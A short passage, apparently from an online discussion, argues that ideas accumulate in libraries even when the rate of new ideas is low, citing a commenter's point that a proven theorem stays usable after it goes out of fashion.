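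Finally, H describes only the works in the latest round, not everything people have ever thought of. Even at 0.33, a new idea arrives every four rounds on average. If libraries keep all of these ideas, the total keeps growing. As djbinder notes, a theorem stays proven, so mathematicians can still use it after it has gone out of fashion.
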